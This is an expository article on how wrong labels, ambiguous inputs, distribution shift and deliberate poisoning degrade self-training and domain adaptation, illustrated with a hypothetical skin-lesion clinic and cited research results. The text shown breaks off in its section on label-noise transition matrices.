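# How wrong labels, ambiguous inputs, mismatched data and manipulation derail self-training and domain adaptation

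## Learning without reliable labels, and four ways it fails

Self-training and domain adaptation are families of machine-learning methods that use unlabelled data. In self-training, a model predicts labels for unlabelled examples and then learns from its own predictions as though a person had supplied them. In domain adaptation, engineers adapt a model trained on labelled data of one kind to data of another kind, usually without labels for the second. These methods are useful because labelling is expensive. A hospital can collect thousands of medical images, for example, but it cannot ask specialists to label every one. However, the extra data sometimes make the model worse. Four causes recur in the literature: wrong labels, inputs with no single right label, data from the wrong distribution, and deliberate manipulation.

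### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training starts from a set of examples, each an input paired with a label that someone recorded. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's output is from the recorded label. It then adjusts the classifier's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the loss. Training repeats these steps many times.

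The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.30 if it was 0.1. The calculation uses the recorded label whether or not it is correct. When the recorded label is wrong and the classifier is right, the loss is large, and the next training step moves the classifier towards the error.

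Here, x is an input and y is its correct label. Then p(x) is how often each input occurs in a population, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct label for x. Their product, p(x, y), is the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels in that population. The label in the training data is ỹ, which can differ from y.

Suppose a clinic wants a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into "benign" and "malignant". Its doctors have labelled 500 photographs, and another 50,000 are unlabelled.

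### Where reliable labels are missing

The clinic's situation is the standard case of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. Guo, Zhou and Li (2022), in *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, write the training objective as L_s + λL_u, where L_s is the average cross-entropy on the labelled examples, L_u is a loss on the unlabelled ones, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the unlabelled examples count. Those examples have no recorded labels to compare with, so L_u needs a substitute. Some methods use a pseudo-label, which is a model's predicted label used as a training target. Others penalise the classifier when its output changes between two altered copies of the same image, which is called consistency regularisation.

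The usual justification for training a classifier on unlabelled photographs is the assumption that inputs close together in a dense cluster share a label, and that the boundary between classes runs through the sparse regions between clusters. Unlabelled data show where the clusters are. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) reviews the theoretical work and reports that unlabelled data help only if the distribution of inputs, p(x), and the function to be learned are related in some such way. If benign and malignant lesions formed a single cluster with no gap, 50,000 more unlabelled photographs would not show where to draw the boundary between them.

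Self-training is one of the oldest semi-supervised methods. In its basic form it runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled pool and note, for each example, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it.
3. Accept as pseudo-labels the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold.
4. Move those examples, with their pseudo-labels, from the pool into the training set.
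5. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the pool is empty or no remaining example passes the threshold.

The teacher model produces the pseudo-labels, and the student model learns from them. They may be the same network at different times.

Amini and colleagues explain why the threshold matters. If the first classifier labelled the whole pool at once, the next would merely reproduce it and perform the same. A low threshold admits many wrong labels. A very high one relies heavily on the classifier's confidence, which may be biased because it rests on so few labelled examples. No threshold avoids errors altogether, and they regard noisy labels as inherent to any self-training algorithm. Suppose that 30,000 of the clinic's photographs pass the threshold in the first round and that 95 per cent of their pseudo-labels are correct. The training set then contains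 1,500 wrong labels, three times the total number of labels from the doctors. The loop above has no step that removes pseudo-labels, so these errors stay in the training set for every later round, where they can feed confirmation bias, a model's growing certainty in its own wrong pseudo-labels.

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when Scudder's *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* analysed a pattern detector that used its own output in place of a teacher. It showed that such a detector never quite becomes optimal, though in practical cases it does almost as well as the optimal one. Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) applied the idea to language. It used two seed words to sort 188 uses of the word "plant" into living things and factories, then spread those labels to 7,350 other uses.

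Semi-supervised learning assumes that the labelled examples come from the same population as the cases the model will work on. In domain adaptation, the labels come from one distribution, the source, and the model has to perform on another, the target. Source labels are also usually plentiful, whereas the clinic has only 500.

Domain adaptation methods differ in which data they may use and when. In the classic form, engineers train the model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, and it stays fixed afterwards. Source-free adaptation is for cases where the source data cannot leave their owner, for example for privacy reasons. Engineers get only the trained model and adapt it on the full unlabelled target set before putting it to use. In test-time adaptation, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) describes it, a model trained only on source data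 adapts to unlabelled inputs while making predictions on them. Tent, an early and influential method of this kind, uses confidence as a substitute for correctness and changes the model so that its predictions on incoming data become more confident.

Conditions may also keep changing after deployment. A driving system trained in clear daylight may meet snow, then rain, then night, without being told when the conditions change. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, survey methods for this setting, in which the model sees each batch of inputs once and is never reset to its starting state. They name two main hazards: the model may lose what it learned from the source, and early errors may compound because later updates build on noisy pseudo-labels.

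Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a score. A language model, for instance, writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. The grader can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model. Where no answer key exists, developers can use a majority-vote reward, which favors answers that match the most common one among the model's own samples. This is a form of self-training in which the most common answer serves as the pseudo-label. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same connection. It uses a single framework for image classifiers that adapt in use and language models that learn from consensus or from a verifier, treating both as systems that improve through feedback during deployment. An error in the feedback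 can therefore harm a language model in the same way that a wrong pseudo-label harms a classifier. At the extreme, either model may collapse, giving nearly the same output whatever the input.

### When learning has derailed

Pseudo-labels are usually noisy, but a model can still benefit from unlabelled data. The natural point of comparison for judging failure is the labelled-only baseline, a model trained on the trusted labels alone. Learning has derailed when the extra data make the model worse than this baseline.

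Guo and colleagues build the same comparison into their formal definition of robust semi-supervised learning. Let A be a learning algorithm, D_l the labelled data, D_u the unlabelled data, and P the performance of the resulting model on test cases. The algorithm is robust if

|P(A(D_l, corrupted D_u)) − P(A(D_l, D_u))| ≤ ε, where ε < |P(A(D_l, D_u)) − P(A(D_l))|.

The first inequality limits the loss that corrupted unlabelled data may cause. The second requires this limit to be smaller than the gain from clean unlabelled data over the labelled-only baseline. Suppose the clinic's 500 labels alone give an accuracy of 80 per cent, and 50,000 clean photographs would raise it by eight points to 88. If corruption lowers that figure by five points, the model still reaches 83 per cent, so the unlabelled photographs helped. If corruption lowers it by twelve, the model ends at 76 per cent, and the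 clinic would have done better to train on its 500 labels alone.

Because the second inequality uses an absolute value, the definition makes sense only where clean unlabelled data help. Suppose that even clean unlabelled photographs lowered accuracy from 80 to 74 per cent. The difference would still count as six points, so an algorithm that lost five more to corruption would pass the test at 69 per cent. A direct comparison with the baseline does not need this condition, and Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) come close to one in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*. They describe accuracy as a function of t, the degree of inconsistency between labelled and unlabelled data, from 0 to 1, and ask that worst-case performance not fall below that of supervised learning on the labelled data.

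Research on transfer learning, the wider field that includes domain adaptation, has a parallel notion called negative transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it as the case in which an algorithm has a higher expected error on the target when it uses the source data than when the same algorithm does not. The algorithm must be the same in both cases because, if a transfer method were compared with the best conceivable method that uses only target data, a poor result might come from the difference between the methods rather than from the source data.

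The two notions compare the model with different baselines. Wang and colleagues' baseline removes the source data and keeps the target data, whereas the labelled-only baseline removes the unlabelled data and keeps the labelled data. When there are no target labels, the labelled-only baseline is the unadapted source model. Wang and colleagues point out that their own baseline is then little better than random, so negative transfer in their sense hardly ever occurs. An adapted model can easily beat that baseline and still be worse than the source model it started from.

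Either comparison requires some correct labels from the population of interest. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* that nobody can compute the gap between the two error rates without labelled target data. Derailment can therefore go unnoticed in the settings these methods are meant for. A practical answer is a trusted set, a small number of examples with checked labels that the engineers keep for validation or correction. Even then, an overall figure can mislead, because a model may beat the baseline on average but fall below it on a rare class, which for the clinic is cancer.

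### Four causes

Each of the four causes breaks a different link between the recorded labels and the population on which the model has to work.

**Wrong labels.** The simplest case is label noise, where an input has one correct label but the record shows another, so that ỹ ≠ y. Suppose a clerk at the clinic mistypes one label in ten at random. About 50 of the 500 labels are then wrong, but the correct label is still the most common within any group of similar photographs. This noise is bounded, which means that for every input the correct label is the one most likely to be recorded. Suppose instead that the doctors mistook every dark streak under a fingernail for a bruise and recorded it as benign. A melanoma under a nail would then almost certainly get the wrong label. This noise is unbounded, and the same doctors would repeat the mistake if they labelled a thousand more photographs. Pseudo-labels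 are also recorded labels, so self-training produces its own label noise even if the doctors made no errors.

**Ambiguous inputs.** Some inputs have more than one correct or defensible label, so p(y|x) is spread over several labels. For example, five pathologists might examine a lesion on the border between the two categories under the microscope and split three to two. Neither label would be a transcription or diagnostic error, but recording only one discards information, because cross-entropy on that label pushes the classifier towards full certainty where the experts have none. A careful second reading would correct the clerk's errors but not resolve the pathologists' disagreement.

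**Distribution mismatch** occurs when the population that supplied the labels differs from the one that supplied the unlabelled or test data. Xiao and Snoek divide such differences into four types, according to which part of p(x, y) changes, and Maharana and colleagues use the same four. The clinic could meet any of them.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the invented clinic |
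|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x), the inputs | p(y given x) | Doctors labelled close-ups from a special camera; the 50,000 are phone pictures |
| Label | p(y), the class proportions | p(x given y) | A third of the labelled lesions are malignant, but only one in a hundred of the rest |
| Conditional | p(x given y), the look of a class | p(y) | Malignant lesions in the 50,000 are mostly of a subtype that is rare among the 500 |
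| Concept | p(y given x), the labelling rule | p(x) | A partner hospital calls "malignant" what the clinic's guideline calls "benign" |

A real change of population may combine several of these types. The phone pictures might also include tattoos and insect bites, for which neither label is right. Research has not covered the four types evenly. Xiao and Snoek found that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods deal with covariate shift, and the survey by Maharana and colleagues covers only that type.

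**Manipulation.** Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Suppose the clinic accepts uploads from the public, and a stranger adds 60 retouched photographs that teach the classifier to call any lesion beside a small blue pen mark benign. Poisoning does not correspond to a single term of p(x, y), because an attacker can alter inputs, recorded labels or the mixture of cases, and the result may look like any of the other three causes. Unlike accidental errors, an attacker's changes are chosen for their effect on this particular learner, so the share of bad data is a poor predictor of the damage. Unlabelled data are especially exposed because engineers gather them in bulk from sources they do not control, and checking each item by hand would take much of the work that using unlabelled data is meant to save.

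The boundaries between the causes depend partly on viewpoint. Xiao and Snoek, for example, list noisy labels as an instance of concept shift, which is reasonable if one looks only at the data, since in both cases similar inputs carry different labels in the two populations. Wang and colleagues give a more extreme example, a source whose inputs match the target's exactly but whose labels are drawn uniformly at random. They class it as a divergence between distributions, although a person inspecting the source would call its labels worthless. Telling the cases apart requires knowing something the data don't show, whether the recorded label was correct for the population it came from. The distinction affects what to do next, because an engineer can correct a clerk's errors but has no error to correct when a partner hospital follows a different guideline. Several causes may also occur together,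 as Guo and colleagues say the categories in their 2024 survey often do in practice.

### Two earlier classifications

Two earlier surveys classify the ways extra data can do harm, one in semi-supervised learning and the other in transfer learning. Some familiar terms have different meanings in these surveys.

In their 2022 survey, Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of corruption in unlabelled data. Distribution corruption means the labelled and unlabelled examples come from different distributions. For example, the labelled set may contain photographs of cats and dogs, while the unlabelled set includes cartoons of them or pictures of planes and ships. Feature corruption means someone has maliciously added a perturbation ξ to an input x. Label corruption means the classes in the unlabelled data occur in highly unequal numbers.

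The last of these names, "label corruption", is misleading because this survey uses it for skewed class proportions, not wrong labels. A remark in the survey explains that label noise affects the labelled set, whereas the survey is about the unlabelled set, and refers readers elsewhere for label noise. The usage changed again in the 2024 survey, which shares two of the three authors. There, the corresponding heading is "label inconsistent" and covers unlabelled examples from classes that are missing from the labelled data. Skewed proportions now come under distribution, and "feature inconsistent" covers both attacks and non-malicious differences, such as greyscale images in a collection of colour ones.

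The 2022 categories also overlap. If the clinic's labelled set is balanced and only one in a hundred of its unlabelled lesions is malignant, the photographs meet the definitions of both label corruption and distribution corruption. A larger problem is that excluding label noise does not fit well with the claim that the three categories comprehensively cover the causes of worse performance after using unlabelled data. Errors in the doctors' 500 labels pass through the teacher into the pseudo-labels for the 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and can lower the student's performance below the baseline even if those photographs are perfect.

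Zhang and colleagues start from a theoretical bound on error in the target domain. Roughly, the target error is at most the source error, plus a term for the divergence between the two domains, plus a constant that depends on the problem. From this bound they derive four factors that can contribute to negative transfer: the divergence between domains, the transfer algorithm, the quality of the source data and the quality of the target data. They call divergence arguably the root of the problem. Wrong labels fall under data quality, since very noisy source data count as poor quality. The list also includes the algorithm, which Guo and colleagues leave out of their three kinds. The same mismatched photographs may ruin the results of one method and barely affect those of another that gives them less weight.

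| Cause | Guo and colleagues, 2022 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Set aside | Part of source data quality |
| Ambiguous inputs | No category | No category of their own |
| Distribution mismatch | Distribution corruption and label corruption | Domain divergence |
| Manipulation | Feature corruption | Not among the four factors |

"Quality", however, covers both the clerk's random slips and the doctors' systematic mistake about fingernails. More data from the same people would dilute the random slips but reinforce the systematic mistake. The four factors leave out deliberate attacks, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a related field.

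Neither scheme has a category for ambiguity. The closest is a remark by Zhang and colleagues that source data may be "inseparable", meaning that no classifier can separate the classes, which they count as a defect of the data. The omission starts with the notation, because both surveys represent a labelled data set as a list of inputs with one label each. The lesion that divided the pathologists then looks like any other entry, and if a second doctor labels it differently, the disagreement looks like noise. A clinic that followed either survey would check its clerks and cameras, and might then hire more experienced pathologists, who would still disagree about the same lesion.

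## How a model's mistakes become its training targets

The same self-training procedure can turn a mediocre classifier into a good one or make it worse. To do better than its teacher, a student must make predictions that differ from some of its training labels, mostly where those labels are wrong. It does worse when the teacher's mistakes spread to inputs the teacher labeled correctly.

### Confirmation bias

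If the clinic's first classifier gives a photographed malignant lesion a 0.6 probability of being benign, the pseudo-label is "benign". Training can lower the cross-entropy on that label only by raising this probability, so the next round produces the same wrong pseudo-label with more confidence. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude the photograph at first, but training on similar photographs with the same wrong label can later push the probability above the threshold.

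*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection across domains, notes that nothing in this loop corrects the mistake, because the only signal is the model's own output. Many systems use a running average of the student's past parameters as the teacher. According to the review, averaging slows the drift but leaves the loop in place, since it works only if the average settles near the truth.

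Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They kept the labels of 500 images and treated about 44,500 others as unlabelled. A 13-layer network trained on the labelled images for ten passes, then generated pseudo-labels for the rest and replaced them after each further pass. The network fitted its own pseudo-labels closely and grew much more certain about the images it had mislabelled. Its error on validation images was 52.44 per cent.

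A network of the same design trained only on the labelled images had a test error of 43.64 per cent, so the extra images appear to have harmed the learning. The comparison is a little unfair to pseudo-labelling, because the plain pseudo-labelling version lacked the labelled-only network's stronger image alterations and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Two changes removed most of the damage. The table gives validation error in per cent.

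| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| With at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, x_p and x_q. It draws a random number δ between 0 and 1, combines the images into δx_p + (1 − δ)x_q, and combines their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70 per cent frog and 30 per cent lorry has the target "0.7 frog, 0.3 lorry". Because such targets rarely give one class a probability of 1, the network becomes less confident overall. If one of the two pseudo-labels is wrong, it affects only part of the target.

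The minimum of 16 labelled images per batch reduces the imbalance between pseudo-labels and true labels. Only 500 of the 45,000 images had labels, so without the minimum, a batch of 100 contained about one labelled image on average. Pseudo-labels outnumbered true labels by 89 to 1. With 16 labelled images in each batch, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1, and every training step includes some correct labels. But with mixup and 64 labelled images per batch, the error rose to 19.40 per cent.

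How well the method worked also depended on the network. With a different design, a Wide ResNet, the error was still 29.50 per cent with 500 labels, even with both changes. Arazo and colleagues found that this network had fitted the wrong pseudo-labels and failed to learn the labelled images properly. Adding dropout and stronger image alterations reduced the error to 10.94 per cent.

### What later methods changed

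Much of the harm occurs early in training. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, studied a toy problem with two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents, using 2, 5, 10 or 20 labels per class. The final accuracy of the pseudo-labels was almost the same for 5, 10 and 20 labels but much lower for 2, so confirmation bias set in abruptly between 5 and 2 labels per class. After about 25 of the 200 training steps, further training corrected the pseudo-labels only slightly. The researchers then added better pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering the points, for five steps at different stages of training, and found that they helped most at the very beginning.

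Pretraining a network on a large collection of other images can also give it a good start. In *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained a semi-supervised method from scratch on bird photographs, 15 per cent of them labelled. As the number of species rose from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and test accuracy fell rapidly. Their remedy combined a pretrained network with a loss that depends less on any single pseudo-label.

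They had tested FixMatch, which accepts a pseudo-label only if the network's confidence on a mildly altered copy of the image exceeds a fixed threshold, usually 0.95. It then trains the network to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. Two successors made the threshold adaptive. FlexMatch sets one for each class, and FreeMatch adjusts its thresholds as training proceeds. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, compared the three methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with one label per class. The errors were 53.19 per cent for FixMatch, 42.68 for FlexMatch and 38.08 for FreeMatch. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images, with 100 labels, FixMatch had the lowest error of the three, at 55.14 per cent, while the other two had errors above 57.

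Thresholds also have a drawback, because the images they exclude lie mostly near the boundaries between classes, where the classifier most needs guidance. When Jiang and colleagues returned some of these images to training with their original pseudo-labels, the results were worse than when the images were left out. When a second network corrected the pseudo-labels first, FreeMatch's error on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.94 per cent. The second network learned its corrections by checking their effect on the labelled images and on confident predictions, so true labels had some influence on it.

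*Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives the true labels a more direct role. The method keeps updating the teacher, rewarding it for pseudo-labels that improve the student's performance on labelled images. Pham, Dai and colleagues also tested it on 2,000 points forming two crescents, with only six points labelled. In a typical run, plain pseudo-labelling started from a bad classifier and ended up misclassifying half the points, including a few of the labelled ones. With the feedback, the student separated the crescents. The feedback supplies a corrective signal that plain pseudo-labelling lacks, although six labels can provide only a limited one.

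It is less clear that the self-training loop is worth running with strong pretrained networks. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested four semi-supervised methods on CLIP and DINOv2, two networks pretrained on very large image collections. Across 12 settings, adapting the network with the labelled images alone often matched or beat the methods that also used unlabelled ones. They got more from unlabelled images by pooling the pseudo-labels of several networks. Because different networks tend to make different mistakes, the others outvote a mistake that only one makes. With a single network, the pseudo-labels of nearby inputs can outvote a wrong one in the same way.

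### When correct neighbours outvote wrong ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which this happens. Its theorem covers a fixed teacher and one student, and has four premises.

1. Every input has exactly one correct label.
2. The classes are separated. Let B(x) be the set of inputs within a small distance of x or of an altered copy of x, such as a crop. For no more than a small fraction μ of inputs does B(x) contain anything with a different correct label.
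3. The classes expand. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets B overlap, and N(V) is the set of all neighbours of inputs in V. Let P_i be the distribution of inputs in class i. Then P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{cP_i(V), 1} for every small set V, with c greater than 3. In other words, any small part of a class has a neighbourhood more than three times its size within that class, or one that fills the class.
4. The teacher's mistakes are a minority in every class. If ā is the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class, ā must be below one third. It also sets the meaning of "small" in the third premise, which covers sets up to a share ā of their class.

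The final value of c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/ā, since a set that holds a share ā of its class can grow by a factor of at most 1/ā.

The student minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. One is how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels. The other is how often its prediction changes somewhere within B(x), which is a strict form of consistency regularisation. If the premises hold, the student's error satisfies

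Err(student) ≤ [2/(c − 1)] · Err(teacher) + [2c/(c − 1)] · μ.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 8 per cent of the photographs overall and 10 per cent in its worst class, the expansion factor is 6, and μ is 0.5 per cent. Then c is the smaller of 6 and 10, which is 6. The first term is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 per cent and the second is 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 per cent, so the student's error is at most 4.4 per cent. If the teacher instead mislabelled a quarter of its worst class, c would fall to 4 and the limit would rise to about 6.7 per cent, even with the same overall error. At c = 3 the first term equals the teacher's own error, and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

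A numerical example shows why the student improves. Suppose there are photographs of 10,000 benign lesions, and the teacher labels 1,000 of them malignant. With an expansion factor of 6, the neighbourhood of those 1,000 contains at least 6,000 benign lesions, of which at least 5,000 have correct pseudo-labels. A student that gives neighbours the same label can repeat the teacher's 1,000 mistakes only by also calling those 5,000 malignant, which contradicts 5,000 pseudo-labels. Calling them all benign contradicts only 1,000, so the correct answer scores better on the training objective, even though the objective uses no true labels.

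The proof uses expansion to show that the training objective, suitably weighted, is an upper limit on the student's true error. A perfect classifier would disagree with the pseudo-labels exactly where the teacher is wrong and would be inconsistent on at most a fraction μ of inputs. Substituting these values into the objective gives the right-hand side of the bound. The student minimises the objective, so its value cannot be higher than the perfect classifier's.

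Expansion is difficult to check because it concerns the whole population, and the images in a training set lie far apart. Wei and colleagues used a generative model, which let them search for neighbouring images that were not in any data set. Their classifier mislabelled 6.3 per cent of the images. About 20 per cent of the images they sampled had a mislabelled neighbour that differed by only 0.024 per pixel on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The set of mistakes therefore expanded by a factor of about 3.2. This is just above the required 3, but every small set in every class must meet this requirement, and the experiment checked only the mistakes as a whole.

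Self-training then raised accuracy from 93.74 to 95.69 per cent. The student correctly labelled 67 per cent of a sample of the mislabelled neighbours, and it corrected those close to a correctly labelled image more often than those further away. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the rise in accuracy, which could have other explanations.

The student's design matters as well as the data. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a crude rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce the rule perfectly from those two words, and then it learns nothing else. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences does better than the rule. To improve on its teacher,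 a student must be unable to fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

The theorem by Lang and colleagues also has weaker requirements. The earlier theorem counts a prediction as inconsistent if it changes for even one input in B(x), and neural networks are easy to fool with tiny, carefully chosen alterations. Lang and colleagues' bounds require only that the student give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours. They also proved that engineers can, in principle, check their version of expansion from a finite sample.

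They also point out that a teacher's mistakes are not random noise, because a model labels the same photograph the same way every time. Each pseudo-label is therefore either certainly right or certainly wrong, which is unbounded noise in the terms used for recorded labels. Running the same teacher on the photograph again cannot correct a wrong label, so any correction has to come from other inputs.

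### Which cause breaks which premise

Wei and colleagues do not connect their premises with the causes of failure. The connections below are inferred from the theorem. They show only where its guarantee no longer holds, and a student may still improve without that guarantee.

Wrong labels, if there are enough of them, threaten the fourth premise first. The CIFAR-10 experiment fits this reading only loosely, because plain pseudo-labelling had no consistency term. With 500 labels, the labelled-only network had an average error of 43.64 per cent, so at least one class must have had an error above the limit of one third, and plain pseudo-labelling did badly. With 4,000 labels, the average error was 19.26 per cent, and plain pseudo-labelling reduced it to 11.40. Mixup and extra labelled images also made training with 500 labels work, so the teacher's error does not have to be below the limit.

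The theorem's guarantee can fail at much lower error rates when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose melanomas under a nail make up 2 per cent of malignant lesions, and the teacher has learned from the doctors to label them all benign. Their neighbours are mostly other melanomas under nails with the same wrong pseudo-label, so the set hardly expands, and there are too few correctly labelled neighbours to outvote the wrong labels. Mistakes scattered through a class are much easier to repair than the same number in one isolated group.

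An ambiguous input violates the first premise. If someone assigns it a single label anyway, nearly identical lesions may end up in different classes, which raises μ. In the example with c = 6, a μ of 2 per cent cancels the whole guaranteed gain, because the bound on the error becomes 3.2 + 4.8 = 8 per cent, the same as the teacher's own error.

Distribution mismatch alone does not violate the theorem's premises, because the teacher can come from another population and only its mistakes on the new one matter. But a teacher trained on close-ups may mislabel more than a third of some class in phone pictures. An insect bite has no correct label on the clinic's list, so the first premise fails. When two hospitals follow different guidelines, the lesions they classify differently are probably alike, and the problem is then the same as with the nails.

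A manipulator can choose which premise to break. For example, 60 retouched photographs with a blue pen mark in a set of 50,000 barely change the error rate. But if they resemble one another more than they resemble the other photographs, they form an isolated group with wrong pseudo-labels.

### Removing noise and forgetting signal

The theorem covers a single round of self-training. If its premises continued to hold with c = 6 as each student became the next teacher, the limit on the error would fall from 8 per cent to 4.4, then to about 3.0, and level off at 2. In practice, repeated self-training sometimes does harm, partly because each student learns from a finite sample and recovers only part of what its teacher had learned.

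*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) isolates this effect in linear regression, where the label is a number. Each true output is a sum of p input features weighted by β, and each recorded label is that output plus random noise with variance σ². The first model, at t = 0, fits n noisy labels. In each later round, the program draws n new inputs, labels them with the previous model and fits a new model to these pseudo-labels. Because there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the program chooses the set with the smallest weights overall.

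In each round, the new model therefore keeps only the part of the old weights that the n new inputs reveal, and the rest becomes zero. If n were at least p, the new model would reproduce the old one exactly.

Whether the discarded part is mostly noise depends on the inputs. In the simplest case that Wu and colleagues solve, inputs vary strongly in one direction, with variance s, and have variance 1 in all others. The true weights lie along the strong direction and have squared length r². Let τ = p/n − 1. For very large p and n, the squared prediction error after round t is the sum of two terms, F_t for forgotten signal and E_t for random error:

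F_t = r²s · (1 − [s/(s + τ)]^(t+1))²

E_t = E_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τr² · s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2), starting from E_0 = σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)².

In the first formula, s/(s + τ) is the share of the true signal that survives each fit. In the second, the previous round's error shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ, and the added term is new random error from the inputs drawn in that round.

When s = 25, τ = 1 and r² = σ² = 1, there are twice as many features as examples. Each fit then keeps 25/26 of the signal, about 96 per cent, and each round of self-training halves the inherited random error.

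| Round t | Forgotten signal F_t | Random error E_t | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |

The sum follows a U-shaped curve, and the best point to stop is t = 2. The error is about 0.91 at t = 4 and 1.18 at t = 5. Learning has derailed by the fifth round because the error is then higher than that of the first model, the labelled-only baseline, which used only the recorded labels. If the rounds continued indefinitely, the error would approach r²s = 25, the error of a model that predicts zero for every input.

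The best stopping point depends on how noisy the first labels were. It moves to t = 3 when σ² is 4 instead of 1. With perfect labels there is no inherited noise to remove, and even the first round of self-training raises the error from 0.07 to 0.19.

Directions with low variance lose their signal fastest. With τ = 1, a direction with variance 2 keeps two thirds of its signal at each fit and has about 30 per cent left by t = 2, while a direction with variance 25 still has 89 per cent. Repeated self-training therefore favours features that vary a lot between inputs, whether or not they are the most useful. If all directions have the same variance, the U shape disappears, and successive rounds either all help or all hurt.

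This failure differs from confirmation bias because the linear model has no confidence to inflate, and its mistakes fade along with everything else it has learned. A classifier can have both problems. Errors can also grow because the inputs change from round to round, as they do in adaptation over a series of domains. A language model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer may collapse.

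The U shape did appear in a deep network. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted at random. They then trained four successive students from scratch, each on new images labelled by the previous model. Test error fell from 47.7 per cent to 43.6 at the second student and then rose to 45.0, so the later rounds reversed part of the improvement but left the error below its starting point. With 80 per cent of labels corrupted, the error fell throughout, as the theory would predict for such a noisy start.

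### Choosing when to stop

The obvious way to find the lowest point on the curve is to test every round on a trusted set. Wu and colleagues propose a rule for when no such set exists. It reuses the noisy labels from the first round and needs no new ones.

For each original example, the rule compares the recorded label with the prediction of the round-t model. This difference is misleadingly small at first, because the first model was fitted to those same labels, noise included. To correct for this, the rule adds the first model's residual, multiplied by a factor that reflects how strongly the predictions depend on the labels used to fit them. The average of the squared, corrected differences approaches the true prediction error plus σ² as the data grow. Since σ² is the same in every round, the round with the lowest estimate also has the lowest error. In simulations, the estimate tracked the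 U-shaped curve, including its lowest point.

The proof depends on conditions that ordinary self-training does not meet. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that every round uses new ones, whereas most programs reuse the same unlabelled pool. The original labels are used only for the first fit, although most self-training methods keep them throughout, and no confidence threshold is applied. Wu and colleagues name reused data, filtered pseudo-labels and nonlinear models as open problems.

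The condition that matters most for the clinic is that the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the input. The clerk's random slips roughly meet it, but the doctors' mistake about nails doesn't, because it always affects the same lesions in the same direction. A stopping rule that compares predictions with the doctors' labels would treat that mistake as part of the signal and choose the round that best preserved it.

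## Wrong labels

Like the stopping rule for self-training, each defence against wrong labels suits only some kinds of noise. The transition matrix, a table of error probabilities, defines these kinds precisely.

### The transition matrix

For K classes, the transition matrix T has K rows and K columns. The entry T_ij is the probability that an example with correct label i has the recorded label j. Each row therefore sums to 1, and the diagonal entry T_ii is the probability that an example with correct label i is recorded correctly.

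Label noise is uniform, or symmetric, if every label has the same probability ρ of being wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other classes, as with the clerk's slips. The diagonal entries of T are then 1 − ρ and all the others are ρ/(K − 1). Noise is class-dependent if the error probabilities depend on the true class but are the same for every example of that class. This could happen if "benign" were the default on the clinic's form, so that hurried staff mislabelled malignant lesions more often than benign ones. Noise is input-dependent if the probabilities also vary between photographs of the same class, as with the doctors' mistake about nails. T then becomes a function T(x).

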